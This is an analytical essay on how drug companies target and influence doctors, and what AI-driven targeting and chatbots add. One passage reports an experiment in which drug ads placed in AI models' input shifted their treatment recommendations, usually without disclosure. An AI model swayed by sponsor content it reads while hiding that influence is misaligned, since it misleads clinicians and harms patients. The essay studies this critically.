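# Targeted AI influence on professional judgment, measured against drug marketing to doctors

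## How drug companies market to doctors, and why it bears on AI

Drug companies market to doctors to change what individual physicians prescribe. This is an unusual kind of selling because the doctor chooses the drug, the patient takes it, and an insurer often pays for it. A seller therefore gains by influencing the doctor. *Following the Script* (2007), by Fugh-Berman, a physician who studies the industry, and Ahari, a former sales representative, says that consumers pay for prescription drugs but physicians control access to them.

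Companies have begun to use AI systems for parts of their marketing to doctors. How far such systems could change expert judgment is an open question, and research on AI persuasion is new. Drug marketing has a longer history, including records of which companies marketed to which doctors and what those doctors prescribed afterwards.

### The representative's work

A drug company sales representative's main job is detailing, which means promoting a drug to prescribers one-to-one. In academic detailing, an independent educator with nothing to sell makes the same kind of visit to improve prescribing. Sergio Sismondo's chapter *Draining and Constraining Agency* describes a former representative who kept a sixty-second pitch for doctors who seemed to have only moments to spare. Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach (2017), in *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally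 and sales representatives specifically*, reviewed 49 studies from many countries and found that most doctors dealt with representatives at least once a month.

Much of a drug representative's skill lies in tailoring the visit to the doctor. Fugh-Berman and Ahari report that representatives notice a tennis racquet or a shelf of Russian novels, ask about the family in the desk photograph, and usually enter what they learn in a database afterwards. They bring journal reprints to a sceptical doctor who trusts only evidence, ask the doctor to explain them, and then request a trial of the drug in situations the doctor had not considered before. They befriend a sociable doctor and later ask for prescriptions as a favour. If a doctor refuses all visits, they bring food for the office staff and flatter them.

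Representatives' visits come with gifts. Any payment, meal, gift or service that a company gives a professional is called a transfer of value. Free samples get representatives in to see the doctor, and a patient who starts on a sample and does well tends to stay on that drug. Lunch for the whole office gets them time with the doctor. A former representative in Sismondo's chapter gave out cards good for ten free coffees at a hospital cart, with the name of his antibiotic on the back, and met his sales quota. Companies also pay doctors to speak to their peers over lunch or dinner, using slides and other material that the company wrote. The arrangement may influence the speaker as well as the audience, since a doctor who is grateful for the fee may prescribe more.

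*Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2019) puts US companies' spending on marketing drugs to doctors at $20.3 billion in 2016. Samples made up $13.5 billion of this, valued at suggested retail prices rather than at what they cost to make. Companies spent $5.6 billion on detailing, which employed more than 70,000 representatives. Drug-related payments to physicians and teaching hospitals came to $979 million, including $381 million to speakers, $210 million to consultants, and $164 million for food and drink.

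From 2015 to 2017, 67% of US physicians received payments from industry, and the share passed 80% in some specialties, including medical oncology, orthopedic surgery and urology. Those figures come from a systematic review by Mitchell and colleagues, summarised in I.M. Matters Weekly's *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020). *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type* (Sayed, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found a lower share, with 57.1% of about 1.45 million eligible physicians receiving at least one payment between 2013 and 2022. A longer period ought to give a higher share, so the lower figure probably comes from a broader definition of who counts as a physician.

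### Why researchers can measure it

Doctors' own reports are not a reliable guide to whether marketing influences them. In a survey of 105 US medical residents included in Fickweiler and colleagues' review, 61% thought that gifts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other physicians. These beliefs cannot both be accurate for the group as a whole.

Prescription records avoid the problem. For each prescription they fill, pharmacies record the drug, the date and the prescriber's identifying number, so an analyst can count prescriptions by doctor, drug and month. Drug companies used these data long before most academics had them. In the mid-2000s the largest dealer in these records, IMS Health, obtained data on about 70% of prescriptions filled in US community pharmacies, according to Fugh-Berman and Ahari. The American Medical Association (AMA) licensed the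 list that let dealers match identifying numbers to doctors' names. Academics can now also use the public prescriber files of Medicare Part D, the drug benefit of the US insurance programme that mainly serves older people.

The payments are public too. Congress created Open Payments, the US database of transfers of value from drug and device companies to clinicians, through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. Its records begin in August 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs it, publishes each year's data by the end of the following June. For 2025, CMS's *Data Overview* lists 17.07 million records from 1,833 companies, covering 667,898 physicians and totaling $14.67 billion. Of that, $3.92 billion was "general payments", which include meals, speaking fees, consulting and the like. The rest was $9.50 billion in research payments and $1.25 billion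 in ownership interests, so the total is misleading as a measure of marketing budgets.

For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* sets the reporting threshold at $13.82 per item, so companies usually have to report a decent lunch, though a cheap sandwich may fall below the threshold. Once a recipient's total for the year passes $138.13, the company must report every item, including those below the threshold.

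Open Payments leaves out free samples, the biggest item in the marketing accounts. It has covered nurse practitioners and physician assistants only since 2021, and it depends on companies to report accurately. The amounts are also so uneven that an average per doctor represents almost nobody. Sayed and colleagues put the median at $48 per physician over roughly a decade, while the top 0.1% averaged nearly $2 million each.

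Researchers can match records of drug company payments to records of prescriptions, doctor by doctor. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, did this for 725,169 Medicare prescribers using 2013 data, and 47.1% of them had a recorded payment. Drug marketing is the best-measured case of influence on experts because few other expert professions have public records of both the decisions each named person made and the favours they accepted.

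### Three kinds of AI influence

Targeted AI influence means using an AI system to move a particular professional's decisions toward an option that benefits a sponsor, using information about that professional or the decision. Moving a choice in this way is steering, whether a person or a program does it. There are three cases, which differ in who talks to the doctor.

**AI that helps a human seller.** The doctor still meets a representative, who arrives better prepared. IQVIA, the data company that grew out of IMS Health, sells an assistant called Field Force Agent. IQVIA (2025) advertises "real-time dynamic targeting" built on a reference database of more than 25 million health professionals in 118 countries. The company's later article, *Embracing intelligence to meet new field engagement challenges* (2026), presents the product as a way for representatives to decide what to do next. The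 product resembles the old database of birthdays and hobbies but draws on far more information, and the doctor still knows that the visitor is there to sell.

**AI that talks to the professional itself.** Doceree, a marketing-technology company, promotes an "AI sales rep" that supplies doctors with information at any hour, alongside human representatives. *The AI concierge* (Everson, 2026), an article on the trade site PMLiVE, likewise describes drug companies moving toward round-the-clock service for clinicians. These sales pitches are evidence that such services are on offer, but not that they work. Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite figures showing that in the mid-2000s a company spent about $150,000 a year on each primary care representative and $330,000 on each specialty representative. Representatives ignored doctors who prescribed little, and an automated representative would remove much of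 the financial reason to do so. It cannot provide meals, however, and how much that matters depends on which part of a human representative's visit persuades doctors.

Some AI advice tools carry a sponsor's interest, and a doctor who goes to one for clinical help may not be thinking about sellers at all. These tools are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians on a specific patient or question during care. OpenEvidence, a free chatbot for doctors, earns its revenue from advertisements, often for drug and device companies, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed for the story behind Gizmodo's article clicked through to the cited sources only when an answer surprised them. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports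 that Doximity, a professional network for doctors, also accepts targeted drug advertisements, while the reference service UpToDate does not. IQVIA's *The evolution of pharma engagement as AI becomes a front door* (2026) describes AI as increasingly shaping clinicians' first encounter with medical information.

An advertisement on the screen influences the doctor, and it can also influence an AI model's answer if it enters the text the model reads. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested this by giving 12 AI models 33 physician-written cases, either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the advertised drug went from being chosen in 0% of responses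 to 100%. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers.

The shift often happened among treatments that were all clinically appropriate, so a doctor reading one answer would have little reason to object. Drug marketing is hard to detect for the same reason, since a single prescription for a reasonable drug is not evidence of influence and the pattern appears only across thousands. The experiment does not show that the advertisements on OpenEvidence or Doximity reach the models behind the answers. The team also did not study whether doctors change their prescriptions when the advice changes, so the 47.6% describes only the software's behavior. Estimating the effect on prescriptions would require the pass-through rate, which is the share of changes in an AI tool's advice that end up as changes in the professional's decisions.

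### The measures of effect

Studies in this field report their results in four ways, and the choice can make the same result look large or modest. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, compared drug industry payments to doctors with the doctors' prescribing for 2014. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, reports ProPublica's figures for internists. Brand-name drugs made up an average of 20% of prescriptions among internists who took no industry money and 30% among those who took more than $5,000.

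When a share rises from 20% to 30%, the percentage-point change is the difference, 10 points. The relative change is that difference divided by the starting share, 10/20, which is a 50% increase. An odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, at 20% and 30 to 70, or about 0.43, at 30%, so the odds ratio is 1.71. Readers often take this to mean "71% more", which considerably overstates the 50% increase. The odds ratio and the relative change are close only when the choice being measured is rare.

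| Measure | Internists' brand-name prescribing, 20% against 30% | AI models choosing the advertised drug, 35% against 47.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point change | 10 points | 12.6 points |
| Relative change | 50% | 36% |
| Odds ratio | 1.71 | 1.69 |

The AI result is larger than the drug marketing result in percentage points, smaller in relative change, and nearly equal in odds ratio. Percentage points are usually the safest measure for comparing studies, as long as they appear with the starting level.

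Elasticity, the fourth measure, is the percentage change in prescriptions that goes with a one percent change in promotion. If a company makes 10% more visits and a doctor's average monthly prescriptions for its drug rise 1%, from 20 to 20.2, the elasticity is 0.1. The ProPublica figures cannot be used to calculate an elasticity, because the comparison group received nothing and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

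### Why paid doctors prescribe differently anyway

The ten-point gap among internists may not be an effect of the money, because no researcher assigned the payments. The Mount Sinai team could infer cause and effect, since it gave the same models the same cases and changed only the advertisement.

Comparisons of paid and unpaid doctors have a selection problem, because companies may pay doctors who already favor their drugs. Suppose payments have no effect, but some internists prescribe brand-name drugs 30% of the time and others 20%, simply out of preference. If companies spent their money on the first group because it generated more sales, the comparison would produce exactly ProPublica's figures. Fugh-Berman and Ahari report that companies ranked physicians from one to ten by how much they prescribed and lavished attention on those at the top. Doctors also select themselves, since one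 who already admires a drug is more likely to accept an invitation to speak about it. A simple comparison therefore cannot refute the AMA's caution, reported in Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026), that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence.

Statistical adjustment can account only for what the data contain. Perlis and Perlis adjusted for sex, region and practice size, but none of these shows whether a doctor already favored a drug. Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues (2018), in *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, linked Open Payments to the Medicare files. Their study was cross-sectional, meaning a snapshot in time, so it cannot show whether the payment or the prescribing habit came first.

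The Mitchell review found a positive association between payments and prescribing in nearly every analysis, but it judged 21 of its 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias. It considered the link probably causal, partly because 25 studies found that larger payments went with more prescribing. That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would also appear if payments had no effect and representatives simply gave the most to the heaviest prescribers.

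Nine of the studies had evidence on timing, which is better but can also mislead. Sismondo's chapter describes a company employee who covered a little over a dozen specialists and offered a research grant of $10,000 or $20,000 whenever one of them prescribed less than he wanted. Prescriptions then rose. But a doctor's prescriptions vary from month to month, and after an unusually low month they would tend to recover without any grant.

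More convincing studies compare each doctor's prescribing before and after a payment with that of similar doctors over the same months, or use a change in access unrelated to any one doctor's habits. Several groups have now applied methods designed to isolate cause, and a 2023 cohort study from Mitchell's team, *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, concludes from this work that payments very likely change prescribing. The raw gap between paid and unpaid doctors is still a poor measure of how much payments change it.

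## Choosing which professionals to approach

Drug companies create the selection problem by deliberately choosing which doctors to visit. Because a representative's time is expensive, a company decides which doctors are worth a visit before it decides what to tell them, and it revises the list as new prescription data come in. The best public accounts date from the mid-2000s, when former representatives and trade magazines described the process in some detail.

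### From pharmacy records to a sales visit

Drug companies start with the prescription records they buy. Once a data dealer has matched these to doctors' names, a company can see how many prescriptions each doctor writes for its drug and for each competing drug, and how the split changes over time. Fugh-Berman and Ahari quote a Merck training guide that told representatives to use each doctor's market share report to plan how to switch prescriptions from other drugs to Merck's. Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, a former representative who spoke at a roundtable covered in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (2005), said representatives knew "to the dime" what doctors were prescribing. Many doctors were dismayed when they found out. In 2006 the AMA began letting doctors hide most of their data from representatives and the representatives' direct managers, though not from anyone more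 senior, and New Hampshire banned the commercial sale of the data.

The company then ranks doctors by prescription volume, usually in deciles. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive explains that each decile accounts for the same amount of business, so the higher deciles contain fewer doctors, who each prescribe more. If doctors write a million prescriptions a year for some class of drug, the top decile might be 500 doctors who write 200 each, and the bottom decile 20,000 doctors who write five each. A visit in the top decile would then reach a doctor who writes forty times as many prescriptions as one in the bottom decile.

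Companies make exceptions to the ranking. Cardiologists and other specialists write relatively few prescriptions, but representatives visit them because primary care doctors often continue those prescriptions for years. One industry article that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite also recommends looking for "hidden gems", doctors who prescribe little now but would change their habits after well-aimed marketing.

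Companies next fit their approach to the type of doctor. A marketing trainer quoted by Fugh-Berman and Ahari sorted doctors by prescribing habits: "spreaders" use a little of every company's product, "loyalists" give one drug to most patients, and "niche" doctors keep a drug for a narrow group. Each type would hear a different message. Companies also classified doctors by attitude. They bought lists that combined the AMA's records with outside data on behavior and personality, and Slattery-Moschkau recalled that representatives built personality profiles and learned a pitch for each.

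Ahari, who sold for Eli Lilly, also had a category for doctors who openly traded prescriptions for favors. He found the best targets among them in the middle of the prescribing ranking, at six, seven and eight. These doctors wanted attention and seldom got it. Every other company's representative was already courting the nines and tens, so another expensive dinner made little impression on them.

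A representative can check later prescriptions to see whether the approach worked. Some doctors agreed with everything Ahari said just to shorten the visit. He could compare their promises with the prescribing data on his computer, and he pressed those who had not kept them to explain why. He also watched the prescriptions of doctors he paid to speak, as one sign of whether they were loyal enough to be given larger audiences.

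This feedback is useful but crude. Columbia Business School's *Research identifies marketing mix strategy pharmaceutical firms* describes a study that followed doctors for 24 months after the launch of a drug for postmenopausal women. The study found that visits and samples could affect prescribing for up to ten months. A rise in prescribing in March might therefore come from a visit the previous May, or be unrelated to any visit.

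### Volume or response

The company needs to know how much a visit would change a doctor's prescribing. Ranking doctors by prescription volume is simple, but it does not measure this. Visiting a doctor who would write the same 200 prescriptions for a drug either way is a poor use of a representative's day.

Marquardt and Ryan (2024), in *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising*, put this as a rule. In the simplest case, a company should visit a doctor if

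πVΔP > c

where π is the profit from a prescription, V is the number of the doctor's patients who could take the drug, ΔP is how much a visit raises the probability that the doctor prescribes it to one of them, and c is the cost of the visit.

Suppose a prescription brings $300 in profit and a visit costs $150. Doctor A has 200 suitable patients, and a visit raises the probability that each is prescribed the drug by 0.2 percentage points, which gives 0.4 extra prescriptions, worth $120. Doctor B has only 60 suitable patients, but a visit raises the probability by one percentage point, which gives 0.6 extra prescriptions, worth $180. A company that ranks doctors by volume would visit A first, although only the visit to B earns more than it costs.

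A company can estimate V from purchased records, but ΔP is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same doctor in the same month both with and without a visit. Manchanda and Chintagunta (2004) used records of visits and prescriptions to estimate each doctor's response separately. For most doctors, each further visit added fewer prescriptions than the one before. Manchanda and Chintagunta calculated that a company could raise its revenue by moving visits from some doctors to others.

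Doctors' response to sales visits differs from their prescribing volume partly because of new patients. *The Devil Is in the Detailing* (Kellogg Insight, 2010) describes a study by Bhatia and Krishnamurthi of 1,000 heavy prescribers and a random sample of 5,000 doctors treating one chronic disease. More than 90% of the time, doctors chose the drug the patient was already taking, and visits influenced a patient's first prescription more than later ones. In a simulation, favoring doctors with the highest percentage of new patients brought in more revenue than the common practice of favoring the heaviest prescribers. No company changed its visits to test this, so the result depends on the researchers' model being right.

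Marquardt and Ryan studied which doctors companies visited to promote eight heavily promoted new drugs. They used meals in Open Payments as a record of visits, so visits without food do not appear. For all eight drugs, companies were more likely to visit doctors who already had more experience with the drug. For five of the eight, they favored over-prescribers, meaning doctors who gave the drug to more patients than doctors at academic hospitals with strict conflict-of-interest policies would have done with a similar mix of patients. They favored under-prescribers for only one. If the main purpose of a visit were to inform, companies should favor doctors who know little about the drug or underrate it.

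Companies also returned to the same doctors. Two years after a drug's launch, only a small fraction of visits went to doctors the company had never visited before. This may partly reflect which doctors let representatives in. But Marquardt and Ryan also found that experienced and over-prescribing doctors increased their prescribing more after a visit, so a company that wanted its visits to raise prescribing had reason to choose them. Grennan and colleagues likewise found that companies target responsive doctors, though for heart drugs these doctors would otherwise have prescribed less than average.

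The analysis so far ignores the company's rivals. They can buy the same records, identify the same responsive doctors and send their own representatives, and the visits may then partly cancel out. Ahari encountered this with the nines and tens. Dong, Manchanda and Chintagunta (2009), in *Quantifying the Benefits of Individual-Level Targeting in the Presence of Firm Strategic Behavior*, included rivals' reactions in their model of drug companies' visits and still found that targeting individual doctors was more profitable than targeting groups. A calculation that holds rivals' visits fixed can overstate what a company would gain, because it leaves out how they would respond to a successful campaign.

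### Estimating an effect for each doctor

In *The Cost of Influence*, Newham and Valente (2023) estimated how much individual doctors differ in their response to payments. They linked Open Payments to Medicare prescriptions for diabetes drugs from 2014 to 2017, for 1,720 doctors in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. Vermont bans most gifts to doctors, so the payments in the data went to doctors in the other two states. The median paid doctor received three payments a year, worth $30 in total. Nearly all payments were in kind, most often a meal.

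Their method, a causal forest, works in three steps:

1. A model predicts how much each doctor would receive in payments, given the doctor's specialty, patients, location and so on. Newham and Valente dropped doctors with extreme predictions, because these had no good comparison in the other group.
2. Another model predicts how many brand-name prescriptions each doctor would write. Subtracting both predictions from the actual figures leaves the unexpected part of the payments and the unexpected part of the prescribing.
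3. An algorithm repeatedly splits the doctors into groups, choosing the splits that make the effect of payments differ most between groups. Doctors who often land in the same group count as similar. The effect for a given doctor is the relationship between unexpected payments and unexpected prescriptions among the doctors most similar to that one.

The "individual" effect is therefore an average over similar doctors. It is also estimated from fairly little data, since the sample has only 414 observations of a paid doctor in a given year.

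Each $10 in payments was associated with 1.9 more brand-name prescriptions before adjustment for the characteristics of doctors and their patients, and with about 0.8 more under the full method. More than half of the raw association was therefore due to selection. The remainder was an average increase of 4.8% in brand-name prescriptions, or about five a year for a typical paid doctor. Estimates for individual doctors ranged from 2% to 11%, and about 80% were positive and statistically significant.

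| Doctors compared | Extra brand-name prescriptions per $10 |
|---|---|
| Many patients with low-income drug subsidies, against few | 0.84 against 0.66 |
| Sicker patients, against healthier | 0.84 against 0.75 |
| Family doctors, against specialists | 0.82 against 0.77 |
| Larger total payments, against smaller | 0.78 against 0.79 |

The doctors who responded most had many low-income patients whose drug costs Medicare subsidized. A plausible reason is that a doctor who likes a representative's drug hesitates less to prescribe it when the patient pays little. The gap between family doctors and specialists is small enough to be due to chance, and neither the doctor's sex nor years in practice made a clear difference. The data don't cover personality, so the study cannot show whether the profiles representatives kept were worth the effort.

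The range of effects gives a rough limit on what better targeting could achieve. The most responsive doctor wrote about 1.7 extra prescriptions per $10, roughly twice the average. A company that knew exactly how every doctor would respond could get that effect from one doctor, but its average would fall as it approached more. Companies did not seem close to that limit. Including doctors who received nothing, the most responsive quarter received an average of $7.61 a year and the least responsive quarter $7.20. This comparison may understate how well companies choose, because the doctors dropped in the first step include those whom companies were most certain to pay.

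Newham and Valente first estimated that $27,239 in payments to doctors added $820,094 to drug costs in Maine and New Hampshire, or $30 for each dollar paid. The version published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, *The cost of influence* (2024), lowers this to $23 and estimates that a national gift ban would cut the cost of diabetes drugs by 2%. The later figure is the better one to use. Neither figure is a company's return on its spending, because the calculation includes gifts to doctors, such as meals, but not the salaries of the sales representatives who bring them.

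The causal claim assumes that doctors' measured characteristics and stable habits explain why some of them receive payments. If a doctor became enthusiastic about a new diabetes drug in 2016, then prescribed it more and accepted more lunches, it would look as if the lunches had persuaded them. Newham and Valente calculated that, to explain away the result, such hidden factors would have to be three times as strongly related to payments as everything they measured. That makes the average effect fairly credible, but I would trust the ranking of individual doctors less.

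### What AI adds

Vendors now sell AI for three parts of this work: choosing the next contact, writing the message and replacing the visit.

Software that suggests whom a representative should contact next, such as IQVIA's assistant, is in effect an attempt to estimate V and ΔP better. Krüger (2026) argues in *AI together now* that sales teams have relied almost exclusively on their own records of past visits, and that AI can now add outside data. That overstates the novelty, since companies were buying pharmacy records and personality data two decades ago. Studies should measure the improvement over those older methods, which is likely to be smaller than the improvement over choosing doctors at random.

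The industry was making large claims for better targeting before the current tools existed. An article in the trade magazine MM+M promoted a system that ranked possible visits by predicted value, and claimed that with accurate predictions, most companies could about double the extra business their sales forces generated. Doubling looks optimistic compared with Newham and Valente's range, although their study covers only small payments for one group of drugs.

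AI-generated messages make it cheaper to match the pitch to the doctor. A company that had to write each message by hand could afford one version for spreaders and another for loyalists, but a language model can draft one for every doctor on the list. *How Agentic Commercial enables more precise field, digital and content engagement* (Moore, 2026) promotes AI for visits, digital contact and content together. Experiments on personalized AI messages have begun to test whether a message written for one doctor persuades better than a good message written for a hundred similar doctors.

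Automated brand representatives mainly reduce c. In the earlier example, a doctor with ten suitable patients and a response of 0.2 percentage points would bring in $6, too little to justify a $150 visit. If an automated conversation cost $5 and worked equally well, that doctor would be worth approaching, and so would thousands of others whom representatives now ignore. It is unknown whether the conversation would work as well without a human visitor or a lunch.

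No controlled study of how any of these tools affects prescriptions appears to be public. A company could run one fairly easily by giving the software to a random half of its sales territories and comparing prescriptions afterwards. Checking whether the doctors the software picked went on to prescribe more would not be enough, because the software may just pick out doctors who were about to do so anyway.

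## What sales visits do to prescribing

A typical sales visit lasts two to five minutes and covers one to three drugs. On average, it slightly increases the doctor's prescribing of those drugs. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect and about whether doctors respond because they have learned something.

### The effect of one more visit

Mizik and Jacobson (2004), in *Are Physicians “Easy Marks”?*, reduced the selection problem by comparing each doctor with the same doctor in other months. A US drug company gave them two years of monthly records on three of its drugs, covering 74,075 doctors, on condition that they kept its name secret. In simplified form, their model is

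yₜ = α + (β₀Dₜ + β₁Dₜ₋₁ + … + β₆Dₜ₋₆) + (φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φ₆yₜ₋₆) + controls

where yₜ is the number of new prescriptions a doctor writes for the drug in month t, and Dₜ is the number of visits the doctor receives that month. The β terms measure what a visit adds in its own month and in each of the next six. The φ terms measure habit, since a doctor who prescribes more of a drug this month tends to prescribe more of it next month too. The controls include free samples, prescriptions for competing drugs and anything that affected all doctors in a given month.

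The term α stands for everything about the doctor that stays constant over the two years, such as the size of the practice. Mizik and Jacobson subtracted each month's equation from the next month's, which removes α because it is the same in both. The total effect of a visit is then

(β₀ + … + β₆) / (1 − (φ₁ + … + φ₆))

For Drug A, which psychiatrists prescribed most, the β terms add up to 0.415 and the φ terms to 0.734. One more visit therefore produced 0.415/(1 − 0.734), or about 1.56, new prescriptions. Visits for the other two drugs produced far fewer.

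| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the market at the start | 3 years | 11 years | 6 months |
| New prescriptions per doctor per month | 13.18 | 8.82 | 2.27 |
| Direct effect of one visit | 0.415 | 0.151 | 0.129 |
| Total effect, including habit | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.153 |
| Visits per extra new prescription | 0.64 | 3.13 | 6.54 |
| Elasticity over 12 months | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.115 |

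The elasticities come from the same estimates. One more visit for Drug A increases a year's visits by 4.8% and adds 1.32 new prescriptions within 12 months, an increase of 0.83%. Dividing 0.83 by 4.8 gives an elasticity of 0.17. Samples had even weaker effects, and each additional prescription took 6 to 73 extra samples.

Mizik and Jacobson concluded that doctors are "tough sells", but even a small effect can pay for the visit, because each new prescription brought two or three refills on average and the representative could promote other drugs on the same trip. They judged that visits made money for Drug A but lost money for Drugs B and C.

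Their method controls for a doctor's fixed traits but not for changes in the doctor's circumstances. If a psychiatrist joined a busier clinic and representatives visited more often because of it, the extra prescriptions would look like an effect of the visits. Mizik and Jacobson tested for this kind of feedback and found nothing that altered their results. They also checked whether representatives had padded their records with visits that never happened, which would make real visits look less effective. When they counted only visits at which the doctor had signed for samples, the estimates were nearly the same.

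### Correcting for targeting

Hardly any studies have found that sales visits reduce prescribing of the promoted drug. Spurling and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of visits in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (2010). Seventeen found only increases in prescribing, six had mixed results, five found no significant relationship, and none found a decrease. In *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues pooled six studies of visits, gifts and company-funded education and found an odds ratio of 2.52. But 13 of the 19 studies in their review collected data at only one point in time, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how much a visit changes prescribing.

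Studies that account for targeting usually report smaller effects. Mizik and Jacobson calculated that a 2001 study by Gönül and colleagues, which did not control for doctors' unobserved traits, implied an average elasticity of about 0.41 across seven drugs. Their own three estimates average 0.12. The two studies covered different drugs, so targeting may not explain the whole gap.

Kremer and colleagues described the elasticities of drug promotion as modest in their meta-analysis of 781 estimates from 58 sources, *Generalizations on the effectiveness of pharmaceutical promotional expenditures* (2008). The elasticities were lower in studies that accounted for endogeneity, meaning that promotion depends partly on the sales it is supposed to explain. Datta and Dave also attributed part of the apparent effect of visits to selection in *Effects of Physician-Directed Pharmaceutical Promotion on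 Prescription Behaviors* (2016).

Albers and colleagues (2010) report a much higher elasticity, but for personal selling in general. Their meta-analysis of 506 estimates from 75 articles gives a mean of 0.34, or about 0.31 after correction for differences in method. Applying that figure to doctors would be a mistake, because the drug company's own records suggest an elasticity nearer 0.1.

Even corrected averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) reanalysed research on consumer advertising with newer corrections for this and other biases, and the average elasticity fell more than fivefold. Their result does not cover sales visits, but the older meta-analyses of selling predate these methods.

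Correcting for targeting can also raise the estimate. In the final appendix to their study of eight new drugs, Marquardt and Ryan compare a simple regression with one that uses differences in visits due to where doctors practice. The second method generally gave a larger estimate. This may be because companies sometimes choose doctors who would otherwise prescribe little, which makes visits look less effective than they are. It may also be because the second method measures the effect only on doctors whose visits depend on location, who may be unusually responsive.

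The most defensible range for the elasticity is roughly 0.07 to 0.17 for one more visit to a US doctor who already sees representatives regularly. A first visit may have a considerably larger effect.

### Repeat visits, decay and rivals

Søndergaard and colleagues (2009) followed Danish general practitioners through successive visits for the same product. Brax and colleagues report that the odds ratio in favor of the promoted drug was 2.39 for the first visit, 1.51 for the second and 1.06 for the third.

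Suppose a doctor initially chose the promoted drug for 20% of suitable patients. The first visit, with an odds ratio of 2.39, would raise that share to about 37%. If each later ratio applies to the share reached after the previous visit, the second visit would raise it to 47% and the third to 49%. The gains would shrink from 17 percentage points to 10, then to fewer than two. Representatives chose whom to visit, so some of the first increase may come from doctors who were about to adopt the drug anyway.

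These figures look far larger than Mizik and Jacobson's, but the two studies measured different things. The Danish study covered a doctor's first few visits for a product and measured which drug the doctor preferred. Mizik and Jacobson's average doctor was already receiving 1.7 to 2.0 visits a month for each drug, so they estimated the effect of one more visit on top of many. Both results could be right if the effect of each additional visit falls quickly after the first one or two.

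The effect of a visit also fades. For Drug A, a visit directly added 0.120 prescriptions in the same month, 0.103 in the next and 0.047 in the fourth month after the visit. By the fifth month the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero. Prescribing habits made the overall effect last longer, but 84% of it still came within a year. That share was 96% for Drug B and practically 100% for Drug C.

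A company therefore has to keep visiting to keep its gains. Mizik and Jacobson's estimates give a rough idea of how much prescribing depends on regular visits. Drug A's 1.73 visits a month, at 1.56 prescriptions each, account for 2.7 of the average doctor's 13.18 monthly prescriptions, or about 20%. The same calculation gives 7% for Drug B and 12% for Drug C. It assumes that every visit adds the same number of prescriptions. If earlier visits added more, as the Danish results suggest, the true shares are higher.

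When one company wins a prescription, a rival often loses it. Datta and Dave found that visits increased demand for the promoted brand but had no substantial effect on demand for the whole class of drugs. If two companies split a market equally and one makes 10% more visits, it gains some of the other's prescriptions. If both make 10% more, they may keep the same shares and pay for more representatives.

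That would help explain why companies kept making visits that appeared to lose money. Mizik and Jacobson report that the number of US representatives almost doubled in five years, to more than 85,000, while the number of doctors stayed the same. They suggest that the industry was in an arms race, and cite another study in which a drug executive said "everyone is afraid to stop it".

Rival companies' visits to doctors probably do not cancel each other out completely. Dubois and Pakes (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Advertising in Dynamic Equilibrium*, simulated a ban on advertising drugs to consumers, allowing companies to adjust the rest of their marketing. Companies also cut back their visits to doctors, and profits fell in all four markets studied, by between under 5% for ulcer drugs and 27.5% for asthma drugs. If promotion only moved customers between rivals, profits should have risen when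 companies spent less on it. Because the simulation banned consumer advertising rather than visits, it does not measure what visits alone add.

### Whether visits inform or persuade

Drug companies say that their representatives keep doctors informed. If so, extra prescriptions after a visit could be good for patients. But if visits work through friendship, brand loyalty or reminders, doctors may be prescribing more without any new reason to. Prescription counts alone cannot show which explanation is right, because prescriptions would rise in either case.

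Marquardt and Ryan, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Pennsylvania State University, looked instead at which doctors respond most. In their model, a doctor's inclination to prescribe a drug to a patient is

u = θD + μ − ψσ²

where D is 1 if the doctor has had a visit and 0 otherwise. The doctor's estimate of how good the drug is for that patient, compared with the alternatives, is μ. The doctor's uncertainty about the estimate is σ², and ψ is how much the doctor dislikes uncertainty. Everything a visit does without teaching the doctor anything goes into θ. The doctor prescribes the drug if u is above zero.

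A visit that informs provides imperfect evidence, s, about the drug's quality. The doctor combines it with what he or she already believes:

new μ = old μ + [σ² / (σ² + σᵥ²)] × (s − old μ)

where σ² is the doctor's uncertainty before the visit and σᵥ² is the unreliability of the visit's evidence. Set σᵥ² at 1. A doctor who has barely used the drug might have an uncertainty of 4, and would move 4/5 of the way from the old estimate to the new evidence. An experienced doctor with an uncertainty of 0.25 would move only 1/5 of the way.

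If doctors respond to sales visits because they learn from them, those who did not know about the drug should respond more than those who did. Inexperienced doctors should respond more than experienced ones, and doctors who underrate the drug should respond more than those already enthusiastic about it. Doctors should also learn less from each repeat visit than from the one before.

Marquardt and Ryan dealt with targeting by using the distance from each doctor's practice to the nearest academic hospital with strict conflict-of-interest rules. Doctors close to such hospitals receive fewer visits. The method assumes that, after adjustment for patients and specialty, distance affects prescribing only through visits. This assumption is debatable because doctors near an academic hospital may also hear more from its specialists.

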